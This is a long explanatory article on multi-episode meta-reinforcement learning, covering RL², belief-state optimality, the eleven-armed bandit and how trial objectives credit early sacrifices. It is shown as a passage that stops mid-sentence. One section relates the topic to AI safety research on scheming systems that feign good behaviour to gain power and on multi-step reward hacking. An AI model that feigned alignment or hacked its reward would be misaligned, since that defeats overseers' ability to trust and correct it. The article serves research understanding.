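# Training agents across several episodes: how meta-reinforcement learning teaches them to give up early reward for later reward

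## Episodes, trials and agents that remember

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In the multi-episode form, the agent attempts one unfamiliar task several times in a row, keeps a memory of what happened, and is scored in training on the reward from the whole series. It can therefore learn to accept less reward on an early attempt when that attempt yields information that improves later ones. Two research groups published the method almost simultaneously in 2016, working mostly with simulated slot machines and mazes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) and *MAGE* (2026) apply it to agents built on language models.

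### One maze, attempted twice

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) generated random mazes of five by five grid cells and placed a target in each. A simulated agent had to find the target from camera images. It earned 1 point for reaching the target, lost 0.001 for bumping into a wall and lost 0.04 for every time step. An attempt could last up to 250 steps. The agent then got a second attempt at the same maze, with the target in the same place.

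The best plan is to search efficiently the first time, remember where the target was, and go straight there the second time. The trained agent roughly followed this plan, averaging 52.4 steps on successful first attempts and 39.1 on successful second attempts.

So far the agent has given nothing up, because finding the target helps the first attempt as much as the second. Now suppose that it comes within sight of the target by a roundabout route, and that a side passage nearby might lead straight back to the start. Looking into the passage takes 10 extra steps, which lowers the reward for the first attempt by 0.4 points. If the passage is a shortcut that saves 15 steps, the agent earns 0.6 points more on the second attempt, so the detour raises the total over both attempts by 0.2 points. The detour is an early sacrifice, meaning that the agent accepts less reward in an early attempt in exchange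 for knowledge that raises reward in later ones. Whether training favours the detour depends on whether it counts reward from the first attempt alone or from both attempts together.

### Tasks, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe a task like the maze as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (in the maze, the agent's possible positions), a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a rule that assigns rewards, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor and a time limit *T*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

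A policy is the rule by which the agent acts. Given a state, it assigns a probability to each action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, written θ. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. The return is the reward that the agent collects, added up over time. Counting from step *k* of an episode, it is

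$$G_k = r_k + \gamma\, r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-k} r_T$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Duan and colleagues set it to 0.99, at which a reward 50 steps away counts for about 60% of an immediate one.

Training then has to find weights that produce high returns. Policy-gradient methods do this by nudging the weights after the agent has acted. In the simplest version, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives under the name REINFORCE, the update for the action *a* taken in state *s* at step *k* is

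$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \gamma^{k-1} G_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. This direction is multiplied by the return, so actions followed by high returns become more probable than actions followed by low returns. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

The sum in *G* stops at *T*, the end of the episode. If the detour through the side passage increases reward only on the next attempt, the sum that multiplies the detour's update includes only the 0.4 points lost, not the later gain.

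This is an instance of the general problem of balancing exploration (trying something whose value is uncertain, to learn about it) against exploitation (doing what looks best on present knowledge). Ordinary reinforcement learning also explores, but it does so across the whole training run. The agent varies its actions, training adjusts its weights, and the policy improves over many thousands of episodes. The finished policy has little reason to explore, except where a discovery can increase reward within the same episode.

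### RL² step by step

In "RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning", Duan and colleagues define a trial as a series of *n* episodes on one fixed MDP, and they train the agent on the total reward over the trial rather than a single episode.

The agent is a recurrent neural network. At each step, the network computes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and receives that list as an input at the next step. The weights do not change within a trial, so only the hidden state can retain what the agent has found out.

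1. Draw a task at random from a distribution of tasks and set the hidden state to its initial value. In the maze experiment, this meant picking one of 1,000 randomly generated combinations of layout and target position.
2. Draw a starting state and begin the first episode.
3. At every step, feed four things into the network: the current observation, the action just taken, the reward that followed, and a flag that is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. (At the very first step, placeholder values stand in for what does not exist yet.)
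4. Let the network compute a new hidden state and a probability for each action, pick an action accordingly, and pass it to the environment.
5. When the episode ends, return the environment to a starting state of the same task, but leave the hidden state alone. Continue until *n* episodes are over.
6. Clear the hidden state and draw a new task for the next trial.
7. After a batch of trials, change the weights so as to raise the expected trial return.

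The quantity that step 7 raises can be written, with the time steps numbered continuously through the trial, as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{trials}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{nT} \gamma^{t-1} r_t \right]$$

The sum now runs to *nT* instead of *T*. It continues across resets as if they were ordinary time steps, so the 0.6 points gained from the shortcut and the 0.4 points lost on the detour count toward the same total.

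Moving the limit would achieve little without the other parts of the procedure. If step 5 cleared the hidden state, the agent would remember nothing from the first attempt when it began the second, and the detour would again lose reward and gain nothing. If the network did not receive its own rewards as input, it often could not identify which task it was in. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, the second of the two founding papers, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) removed that input from a similar agent, and its performance on slot-machine problems fell to chance.

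Task variety also matters, because an agent trained on a single maze could store the route to the target in its weights and never need to search. Duan and colleagues point out that when tasks vary and call for different strategies, the agent must act on its belief about which task it is in. To do that, it has to use the history of the trial.

The recurrent part of the network is a layer of 256 gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose gates control how much of the old hidden state is kept at each step. This makes the network easier to train on long sequences. A final layer turns the GRU output into action probabilities. For the mazes, two image-processing layers first compress a picture of 40 by 30 pixels. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that reset part of the hidden state at the start of each episode, and found no improvement.

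For step 7 they used Trust Region Policy Optimization, an off-the-shelf policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They combined it with a baseline, a learned prediction of the return that is used to reduce noise in the updates. Neither is specific to trials. The algorithm receives a longer stretch of experience than usual and treats it as one piece.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

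Two kinds of learning happen here, and *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses their standard names, the outer loop and the inner loop. The outer loop slowly changes the weights over many trials on many tasks (up to 5,000 rounds of updates in the maze experiment). The inner loop is the fast adaptation within one trial. In RL², the inner loop consists entirely of changes in the hidden state.

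Wang and colleagues showed the separation by setting the learning rate to zero after training. With their weights frozen, the agents still improved at each new task with experience, because the weights encoded a procedure for learning. That procedure need not resemble the algorithm that trained the weights, and can differ from it in how it explores and how fast it adapts.

Beck and colleagues also describe model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a well-known meta-RL design whose inner loop, unlike that of RL², changes the weights. The outer loop finds good starting weights, and the inner loop adjusts them with a policy-gradient step on the new task. MAML has to collect whole episodes before it can adapt, whereas an RL² agent can adjust after every step, even halfway through its first episode. But the RL² agent's learned procedure is fitted to its training tasks, and Beck and colleagues warn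 that it may generalise poorly to tasks outside that range.

They also describe RL² in a way that makes early sacrifice easier to understand. A whole trial can be treated as one long episode of a bigger problem, called a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state, namely which task this is, stays hidden from the agent. Giving up reward in the first attempt to gain more in the third is then like giving up a pawn in chess for a later attack. Reinforcement learning has always been able to learn such trades *within* an episode.

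### The other founding paper, and its different vocabulary

Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind in London, developed essentially the same method while Duan and colleagues were working at Berkeley and OpenAI. They describe the RL² work as "parallel" to their own. They started from a 2001 result in supervised learning by Hochreiter and colleagues, who showed that a recurrent network can learn new functions without changing its weights if it receives the correct answer to the previous question as an extra input. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the previous action and its reward. Their network was a long short-term memory (LSTM), an older relative of the GRU, and their outer loop used a different policy-gradient method, advantage actor-critic.

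The two papers also differ in their tasks. Duan and colleagues mostly used problems with little structure to exploit, such as slot machines with independent payout rates. Wang and colleagues were more interested in families of tasks with a hidden regularity, which a learned procedure can exploit to beat a general-purpose one.

The papers use the same words for different things. Wang and colleagues use "episode" for one whole stay on a task, with the hidden state cleared only at its start. Duan and colleagues call this a "trial". For Wang and colleagues, a "trial" is a smaller unit, which is a single lever pull in the slot-machine experiments, a pair of steps in a decision task borrowed from neuroscience, and 20 to 30 steps for an efficient agent in a visual task modelled on experiments with monkeys. Later authors also call the longer unit a "lifetime". So "the agent explores at the start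 of the episode" can mean two different things, depending on the paper.

### Why the length of the sum matters for AI safety

Much of what worries AI safety researchers involves a system giving something up now for an advantage later, possibly when nobody is checking. Multi-episode training deliberately gives an agent a reason to sacrifice reward in one episode for reward in the next, which training on single-episode return does not. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long study of whether training could produce systems that feign good behaviour to gain power, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit the designers call an episode. The "incentivized episode" is the period of time whose consequences training actively punishes a model for ignoring. In RL², the designers know that the incentivized episode is the entire trial, but in other training set-ups they may not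 have checked. Keeping the incentivized episode short doesn't guarantee that a model's goals will be short-term. *Scheming AIs* notes that a model rewarded only for the coins it collects within ten minutes could still learn the goal of collecting coins for ever. *MONA* (2025), which proposes short-sighted training as a defence against multi-step reward hacking (plans that score well in ways the designers did not intend), likewise acknowledges that removing the incentive for such plans does not rule them out.

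### Two senses of "deliberate"

Saying that the agent in the maze takes the detour deliberately can mean that the *designers* chose an objective that favors the detour, or that the *agent* represents the second attempt, estimates the value of a shortcut there, and takes the detour for that reason. The designers' intention does not imply that the agent reasons this way.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in general terms, between what a system is optimized to do and what, if anything, it optimizes for. For example, people have optimized bottle caps to keep water in a bottle, but a bottle cap doesn't run any optimization itself. On their account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm and can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

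In the maze example, the outer loop might have taught the agent only a habit of looking into side passages in a new maze. As long as the mazes resembled those in training, this habit would earn the same trial return as weighing the reward lost now against the reward gained later. The difference would show only under changed conditions. Given information that there would be no second attempt, an agent with the habit would still inspect side passages, while an agent that weighed the later gain would head for the target.

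Researchers have only partly settled which of the two an RL² agent resembles. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought this line of research came closer than any other to producing networks that run their own optimization process. Wang and colleagues were more cautious about their own agent, whose choices in the two-step decision task followed a pattern that neuroscientists usually read as a sign of planning. They noted that a system without planning can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way, and they suspected that their network did this.

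In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared both the behaviour and the internal computations of trained agents with those of a Bayes-optimal agent, which updates its beliefs about the task correctly and always takes the action with the highest expected reward under those beliefs. On several prediction and slot-machine tasks, they found that the trained agents acted like the Bayes-optimal ones and had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other. This is decent evidence that such networks keep track of what they have learned about the task in roughly the right form. It is weaker evidence of deliberation, since a network could track the right beliefs and still use a learned rule to turn them into actions, without comparing plans.

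## Why giving up reward early can be optimal

In the maze example, looking into a side passage lowered the agent's reward by 0.4 points, and a shortcut would have raised it by 0.6 points on the next attempt. The agent cannot know whether the passage is a shortcut until it looks. If the probability is *q* and one more attempt follows, the detour increases total reward on average when 0.6*q* is greater than 0.4, so *q* must be above two-thirds. With two further attempts, the agent can use the shortcut twice, so *q* only has to be above one-third. With five, the threshold drops to about 13%. Whether the detour is the best move therefore depends on how likely the agent has reason to believe a shortcut is, and on how many attempts remain.

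### Beliefs as part of the state

The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process includes both of these in the definition of the problem. As in Beck and colleagues' description of RL², the whole trial is a single decision problem. Here, its state combines the ordinary state *s*, such as the agent's position in the maze, with a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every task the agent might be facing. At the start of the trial, *b* matches how often each task occurs. After each step, Bayes' rule updates the belief by multiplying each task's probability by the probability of the latest observation under that task, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

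In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) call the pair (*s*, *b*) a hyper-state and credit the framework to Bellman in 1956, Martin in 1967 and Michael Duff, whose 2002 thesis dealt with ways of computing its solutions. Control engineers had met the same problem by about 1960, when Alexander Feldbaum named it dual control. The inputs that steer an unfamiliar machine also reveal how it responds, so a good controller has to consider both effects when choosing them.

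With *k* steps left in the trial, the best achievable expected return satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

$$V_k(s,b)=\max_a\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r\mid s,b,a\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{k-1}(s',b')\mid s,b,a\big]\Big\},\qquad V_0=0$$

The primes mark the state and belief one step later. Both expectations average over all the tasks still possible under *b*, weighted by their probabilities. When an episode ends, *s*′ resets to a starting state, but *b*′ keeps everything learned so far. For *N* episodes of *H* steps each, *k* starts at *N* × *H*.

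The Bayes-optimal policy takes the action that maximises expected return in every hyper-state. No other policy can earn more on average over these tasks unless it is given extra information about the task it faces.

### Where information enters

The effect of information is easiest to isolate in a bandit, a task modelled on a row of slot machines. The agent pulls one of several arms at each step, and the only thing that changes between pulls is its belief. With *k* pulls left, the value of pulling arm *a* splits into three parts:

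$$Q_k(b,a)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r\mid b,a]}_{\text{reward now}}+\gamma V_{k-1}(b)+\gamma\underbrace{\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V_{k-1}(b')\mid b,a\big]-V_{k-1}(b)\Big)}_{\text{value of information}}$$

The middle part is what the remaining pulls would be worth if the agent learned nothing from this one. It is the same for every arm, so it cannot affect the choice. The agent should pick the arm with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of information. It is therefore optimal to pass up the arm with the highest immediate reward whenever another arm's discounted value of information is greater by more than the difference in immediate reward.

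*BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a paper on extra rewards that encourage exploration, traces the idea to Howard's 1966 work on decision theory and lists several later versions. Dearden and colleagues (1998) used an upper bound on it, the expected gain from learning how good an action really is. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003) described it as the value of a change in beliefs, measured by its effect on future decisions. Ryzhov and Powell (2011) defined it for bandits as the expected rise in the believed mean reward of the best arm. The bracket above equals this expected rise when one more pull remains.

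On average, the value of information is never negative, because an agent with correct probabilities could always ignore what it learned, but it is often zero. Information has no value if it arrives on the last pull of a trial, because *V*₀ is zero, or if it would not change any later choice. Zintgraf and colleagues stress that a Bayes-optimal agent reduces its uncertainty only insofar as this raises its expected return within the time available. For example, it would not explore a side passage that could not shorten its route.

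### The eleven-armed bandit

Wang and colleagues built an eleven-armed bandit in which the sacrifice is unusually clear. A trial consists of five pulls on the same machine, and each pull can be treated as a one-step episode. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The target changes at random from one trial to the next. The eleventh arm is informative because it pays a tenth of the target's number, so a payout of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target.

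On the first pull, an ordinary arm has a one-in-ten chance of giving a reward of 5 and otherwise gives 1, for an average of 1.4. The informative arm gives 0.55 on average and never more than 1, so choosing it gives up 0.85 in expected reward.

The totals that follow are arithmetic from these payoffs, not figures that Wang and colleagues report. An agent that starts with the informative arm earns 0.55 and then 5 on each of the four remaining pulls:

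$$0.55 + 4\times 5 = 20.55$$

The obvious alternative is to try the ordinary arms one by one and stay with the target once it turns up. By pull *j*, this search has found the target with probability *j*/10, so pull *j* earns 1 + 4*j*/10 on average:

$$1.4+1.8+2.2+2.6+3.0=11.0$$

An agent that tries one ordinary arm first, and pulls the informative arm only if that fails, earns about 17.4. This is less than it would earn by starting with the informative arm, because it has one fewer pull left to use what it learns.

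| Pulls in the trial | Informative arm first, no discount | Search, no discount | Informative arm first, discount 0.8 | Search, discount 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.40 | 0.55 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 3.20 | 4.55 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 10.55 | 5.40 | 7.75 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 20.55 | 11.00 | 12.36 | 6.81 |

With a single pull the informative arm always loses, however patient the agent is. With two pulls the outcome depends on the discount factor, and the split into reward and information shows why. An agent that learned nothing would earn 1.4 on its last pull. After the informative arm it earns 5, so the value of information is 3.6. After an ordinary arm it earns 1.8 on average, so the value of information is 0.4. The informative arm leads by 3.2 in information and trails by 0.85 in immediate reward, and it is the better choice when

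$$3.2\,\gamma > 0.85,\qquad\text{that is, } \gamma > 0.27 \text{ (approximately).}$$

With five pulls, the threshold falls only a little further, to about 0.22, because rewards several pulls away hardly count at such low discount factors.

"Optimal" throughout means earning the most reward on average. The informative plan always earns between 20.1 and 21 over five pulls, while the search earns 25 if the first guess is lucky and only 5 in half of all trials. A Bayes-optimal agent ignores this spread. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as neutral towards risk and ambiguity, where neutrality towards ambiguity means acting in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds. Its modified training procedures produced agents sensitive to both. A cautious agent would still choose the informative arm in the eleven-armed bandit, but where the information is unreliable, the cautious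 choice may not have the highest average reward.

### What the trained network did

Wang and colleagues trained a 48-unit LSTM network on five-pull trials with a discount factor of 0.8, far above the threshold. The network learned the optimal strategy of pulling the informative arm once and then pulling the target for the rest of the trial.

Two standard bandit algorithms did not find this strategy. Thompson sampling, which samples a hypothesis according to its current probability and chooses the best arm under that hypothesis, searched the ordinary arms even when Wang and colleagues gave it the correct starting probabilities. Under every hypothesis, some ordinary arm gives a reward of 5 and the informative arm gives at most 1, so Thompson sampling always chooses an ordinary arm. The upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB), which favours arms that might still have high rewards, did worse,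 trying every arm once even after it had found the target.

Wang and colleagues helped the network in two ways. They fed it the previous payout in one-hot form, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the payout, so it did not have to tell 0.2 from 0.3 on a continuous scale. They also used entropy regularization, a training bonus for spreading probability over many actions, and lowered its weight from 1.0 to 0.0 during training. The bonus probably matters a good deal, because until a network can use the informative arm's payout, pulling that arm only loses 0.85 in reward, and a network that stops pulling it at this stage will never learn to use it.

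The experiment shows that the outer loop can discover the value of giving up early reward and encode that behavior in the weights. But a fixed habit would have been enough here, as with the side passages in the maze. The informative arm was always arm 11 and every trial had five pulls, so the right rule was always to pull arm 11 first and then the arm its payout indicated.

### Why ordinary training approximates the optimum

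Wang and colleagues trained their network without computing a belief for it or solving a Bellman equation. Those calculations are feasible for the eleven-armed bandit, but Zintgraf and colleagues call them hopelessly intractable for most interesting problems, because the number of possible histories grows too quickly. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training can reach a similar result without them.

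Among all the training trials in which the agent has pulled arms 1 and 2 and received a reward of 1 each time, the target is arm 3 in an eighth, arm 4 in another eighth, and so on up to arm 10. These are the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns after two failures. The network's only input is the history, which is the same in all these trials, so its action probabilities must also be the same. Raising its average return over these trials is therefore the same as raising its expected return under the correct belief. In Ortega and colleagues' terms, the process that generates the training data has already filtered it by Bayes' rule, and the network only has to fit the filtered data.

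Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to predict tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. An ideal predictor needs to remember two numbers, the counts of heads and tails so far, and its possible memory states form a regular lattice. When they plotted the memory states of a trained 20-cell LSTM, they found a very similar lattice.

To learn to give up early reward, a network has to be trained on the reward it earns while it doesn't know which task it faces. Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a network to imitate experts who already know the task, but this produces a Thompson sampler rather than a Bayes-optimal agent. In the eleven-armed bandit, such an expert would go straight to the target arm, so the network would have no examples of pulling the informative arm.

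It also depends on training finding the best policy available, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The architecture, optimiser and memory capacity can all prevent this. If every history needs a different response, the number of responses to learn grows exponentially with the length of the trial.

Even a perfectly trained agent would be optimal only for the distribution of tasks it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities always summed to one, so each arm gave information about the other. These agents did about as well as a leading general method on such bandits. But when the arms were unrelated, they did worse than agents trained without this regularity, as one would expect if they had learned to rely on it.

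### How close trained agents come

Gittins indices, a 1979 method, are a good benchmark for bandits with independent arms because they identify the best arm to pull without a search through all possible futures. Wang and colleagues compared their agents with this method on two-armed bandits over 100 pulls. The agents beat Thompson sampling and UCB but did worse than Gittins indices. The comparison somewhat favors the agents because it averages the best five of 100 randomly chosen training configurations, which were picked on separate test trials.

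Mikulik and colleagues tested Ortega and colleagues' claim directly and found that their trained agents acted like Bayes-optimal ones. They trained ten networks on each of ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. Every task lasted 20 steps and was simple enough to have a known optimal solution. Separate training runs differed at first, then converged on the same policy.

Mikulik and colleagues fitted one function to translate the network's memory states into the optimal agent's beliefs, and another to translate those beliefs into memory states. States translated from the network to the optimal agent produced nearly the same outputs, but states translated the other way often did not, probably because the networks kept distinctions that make no difference to the output. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads call for the same prediction, so an ideal predictor stores them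 identically, but a trained network may not. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well into correct beliefs, because a large random network tends to give every history its own state. Finding correct beliefs in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network works like the optimal agent.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested agents on a task with episodes and resets. The agent had to find a hidden goal in a five-by-five grid, with 15 steps per episode. The Bayes-optimal policy searches the cells systematically and, from the second episode on, performs as well as a policy that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD, which trains a separate part of the network to represent the belief, reached that level by the third episode, while a version of Thompson sampling for such tasks needed six episodes.

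None of these tasks requires agents to give up much early reward. In the grid, as in the original maze, finding the goal raises reward in the first episode too. In the two-armed bandits, either arm might be the better one, so exploring is also a reasonable gamble. Agents could be close to optimal on all of these tasks and still fail on ones where getting information means accepting a certain loss of early reward.

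*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tested that case by comparing a standard RL² agent with one whose memory was trained only to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate network learned to act on that memory. On two-armed bandits, both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return, consistent with the results of Mikulik and colleagues.

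A harder test was the Tiger problem, in which the agent faces two doors. Opening one gains a treasure worth 10 points, and opening the other releases a tiger and loses 100. The agent can also listen for a hint about the tiger's position, which loses 1 point. If hints are right 80% of the time, opening a door at once yields −45 points on average, opening one after a single hint yields −12, and opening one after two hints that agree yields about +3.5. These averages are calculated from the rules above and exclude the points lost by listening. The agent therefore has to keep listening until it is confident enough about where the tiger is. Both agents managed this in the easier versions. When the hints were only 70% reliable and the tiger had a 10% chance of moving at every step, only the agent with predictive training came close to the optimum.

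Kuo and colleagues then ran a nearly identical version of the eleven-armed bandit, with six pulls, a discount factor of 0.95 and the payout given as a plain number instead of a one-hot list. The agent with predictive training found the optimal policy. The RL² agent learned to give up reward at the start by pulling the informative arm, but did not consistently use the information afterwards.

Kuo and colleagues attribute the failure to poor internal representation, and the other agent's success on the same inputs supports this explanation. But the one-hot encoding may not alone explain why Wang and colleagues' network succeeded, because the two experiments also differ in the type and size of the network, the trial length and the discount factor, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

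Over six pulls, a flawless arm-by-arm search earns 14.4 on average, without discounting. An agent that pulls the informative arm first earns more if it hits the target on just over 44% of its remaining pulls (again by calculation). Training can therefore favour the half-learned strategy of giving up reward on the first pull long before the network has learned to use the information reliably.

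## How the rewards of a trial are added up and credited

How much credit an early action, such as the informative pull, gets for later reward depends on how the designers add up a trial's rewards and how the training algorithm assigns them to individual actions.

### Credit for an action in the first episode

REINFORCE multiplies the direction that makes an action more probable by the return that followed it. The same rule can be derived for a whole trial. The probability of a trial is a product of the task's probabilities and the agent's action probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the weights θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per action, and the gradient of the expected trial return multiplies each term by the trial's total reward. Rewards that came before an action then drop out, because the action could not affect them and their contribution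 averages to zero. Without discounting, this leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,k}\mid h_{i,k})\Big(\underbrace{\sum_{k'=k}^{T}r_{i,k'}}_{\text{rest of this episode}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=i+1}^{n}R_j}_{\text{later episodes}}\Big)\Bigg]$$

where *h* is everything the agent has observed since the trial began and *R*ⱼ is the total reward of episode *j*. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, prove a more general version for agents that play against opponents who are themselves learning. Theirs covers several games running in parallel, and with a single game it reduces to the formula above.

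The later-episodes term lets the agent learn to give up early reward for later reward. When the detour in the maze reveals a shortcut, this term adds the 0.6 points gained on the second attempt to the number that multiplies the detour's update, raising it from −0.4 to 0.2.

The formula gives every action in the first attempt the same credit from later episodes, including the ones that bumped into walls, so it doesn't identify the detour as the cause of the gain. Only averaging over many trials separates the useful actions from the rest, because a faster second attempt follows a look into a passage more often than it follows a bump. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that this kind of noise grows with the time horizon, since the effect of one action is mixed with the effects of all the others.

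The formula also applies when something other than knowledge links the episodes. In the games that Meulemans and colleagues study, opponents adjust their strategy after each round of episodes, and the later-episodes term rewards the agent for steering that adjustment. When opponents learn from many parallel games at once, a single action changes them only slightly. In that setting, an earlier method called M-FOS gave the current episode too much weight and lost the signal from later ones.

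### What each objective pays for

Designers can weight the episodes of a trial in several ways. With *n* episodes, four common choices are

$$J_{\text{sum}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i,\qquad J_{\beta}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,i-1}R_i,\qquad J_{K}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=K+1}^{n}R_i,\qquad J_{\text{final}}=\mathbb{E}\,R_n$$

Here β is a cross-episode discount between 0 and 1, and *K* is the number of free episodes at the start, whose rewards do not count. We can compare them using a three-episode trial in which the agent can give up *c* points in the first episode to gain *g* points in each of the other two.

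| Objective | Weight of episodes 1, 2 and 3 | The sacrifice pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Each episode on its own | 1, 0, 0 | never |
| Plain sum | 1, 1, 1 | *c* < 2*g* |
| Cross-episode discount, β = 0.6 | 1, 0.6, 0.36 | *c* < 0.96*g* |
| One free episode (*K* = 1) | 0, 1, 1 | *g* > 0 |
| Final episode only | 0, 0, 1 | *g* > 0 |

For the maze detour, *c* is 0.4 and, if the passage is certain to be a shortcut, *g* is 0.6. The detour then increases the trial's discounted return only if the cross-episode discount is above 0.67 when one more attempt follows, or above 0.46 when two do.

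Beck and colleagues define the general meta-RL objective so that rewards from the first *K* episodes of a trial don't count. Setting *K* to zero gives the plain sum over all episodes. MAML is typically at the other extreme, with only the last policy's returns counted.

Under the plain sum, the agent has to learn when information is worth the reward it gives up to get it. In a free episode, lost reward doesn't count, so a 100-step detour that loses 4 points is worth taking even if it saves only one step, or 0.04 points, on the next attempt. An agent trained this way may look very willing to sacrifice reward, but it has only learned to ignore reward in certain episodes and has never had a reason to weigh the loss against the gain. Beck and colleagues note that free exploration allows more risk-taking but wastes training resources when the risks go wrong. In their running example, a robot cook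 has to learn its way around a new kitchen. If the first episode were free, the objective would not penalize the robot for breaking dishes during it.

Scoring only the final episode goes further, because the agent then has no reason to use what it has learned until the end. *MAGE* adopts this aim for language-model agents with three episodes per trial. It rewards each episode with its improvement over the one before, *R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁, counting the return before the first episode as zero. Added up, these differences cancel to leave only the final return:

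$$R_1+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3$$

According to *MAGE*, the policy therefore has no incentive to maximise reward in the first two episodes. But the training procedure also applies a cross-episode discount of 0.6, and then the cancellation is incomplete. If the discount applies once per reset, an action in episode 1 gets credit for

$$R_1+0.6\,(R_2-R_1)+0.36\,(R_3-R_2)=0.4R_1+0.24R_2+0.36R_3$$

These weights leave aside the discount within episodes. The printed formula could also mean that the final improvement counts twice, which would raise the weight on *R*₃ to 0.72. The weight on *R*₁ is 0.4 on either reading, so the objective that drives the updates still rewards early success.

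*MAGE* offers as evidence a "slow-start, high-finish" pattern in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where success rose from 40.6% to 77.3%. These figures are pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once within *k* attempts, which cannot fall as *k* grows. An agent that learned nothing and had a 40.6% chance of solving any puzzle on each attempt would reach 79% after three attempts. Such an agent would score lower in practice because real puzzles vary in difficulty, but the rise alone is poor evidence that *MAGE*'s agent gave up early reward to learn something.

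### The discount inside RL²

Duan and colleagues did not set a separate cross-episode discount. Their per-step discount has the same effect, because it runs through the whole trial and multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ whether or not a reset lies in between. If every episode lasts *T* steps, moving a reward to the same point in the next episode multiplies its weight by

$$\beta=\gamma^{T}$$

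With Duan and colleagues' discount of 0.99 per step, reward one episode away keeps about 90% of its weight if episodes last 10 steps, but about 8% if they last 250 steps, the limit in the maze. At a fixed discount, how much an agent values the next episode therefore depends on episode length. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* avoids this dependence by using separate discounts within and between episodes.

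The 8% is a worst case for the maze, since an attempt ends when the agent reaches the target. An average successful first attempt takes 52.4 steps, over which reward keeps about 59% of its weight. If the shortcut's 0.6 points arrived all at once, the detour would be worth taking as long as they came within about 40 steps.

The general objective in Beck and colleagues' survey restarts the discount in every episode, and they note that it otherwise matches the RL² objective. With 250-step episodes and γ at 0.99, restarting has the odd effect that a reward on the first step of episode 2 counts about twelve times as much as a reward one step earlier, at the end of episode 1.

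Discounting also affects long trials made up of short episodes. Duan and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated problems with ten states, five actions and 10-step episodes. Over trials of 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2 points on average, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. Over 100 episodes, it earned 1,913.7, while an optimistic form of Thompson sampling earned 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that the outer loop's learning problem gets harder as trials get longer. The discount may also have contributed. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, rewards much more than 100 steps, or ten episodes, ahead hardly count. For an action in the first episode, reward in the hundredth has about 0.005% of its full weight. An agent trained this way should stop exploring sooner than is best for total reward, which is the measure used to compare the algorithms.

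### Carrying credit across a gap

The baseline in RL² training is a value function *V*, which forecasts from the history so far how much reward is still to come. Besides reducing noise, a good forecast shortens the delay between an action and its credit. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method in Schulman and colleagues' paper and one that Duan and colleagues used for RL², starts from the surprise at each step:

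$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)$$

When the agent looks into a passage and sees a shortcut, a value function that has learned what shortcuts are worth immediately predicts more future reward. The prediction error at that step is positive, so the detour gets credit in the first episode for reward that will arrive in the second. Schulman and colleagues show that an exact value function turns every delayed effect into an immediate one in this way.

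Value functions are never exact, so GAE also adds in later surprises, with weights that shrink at a rate set by a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

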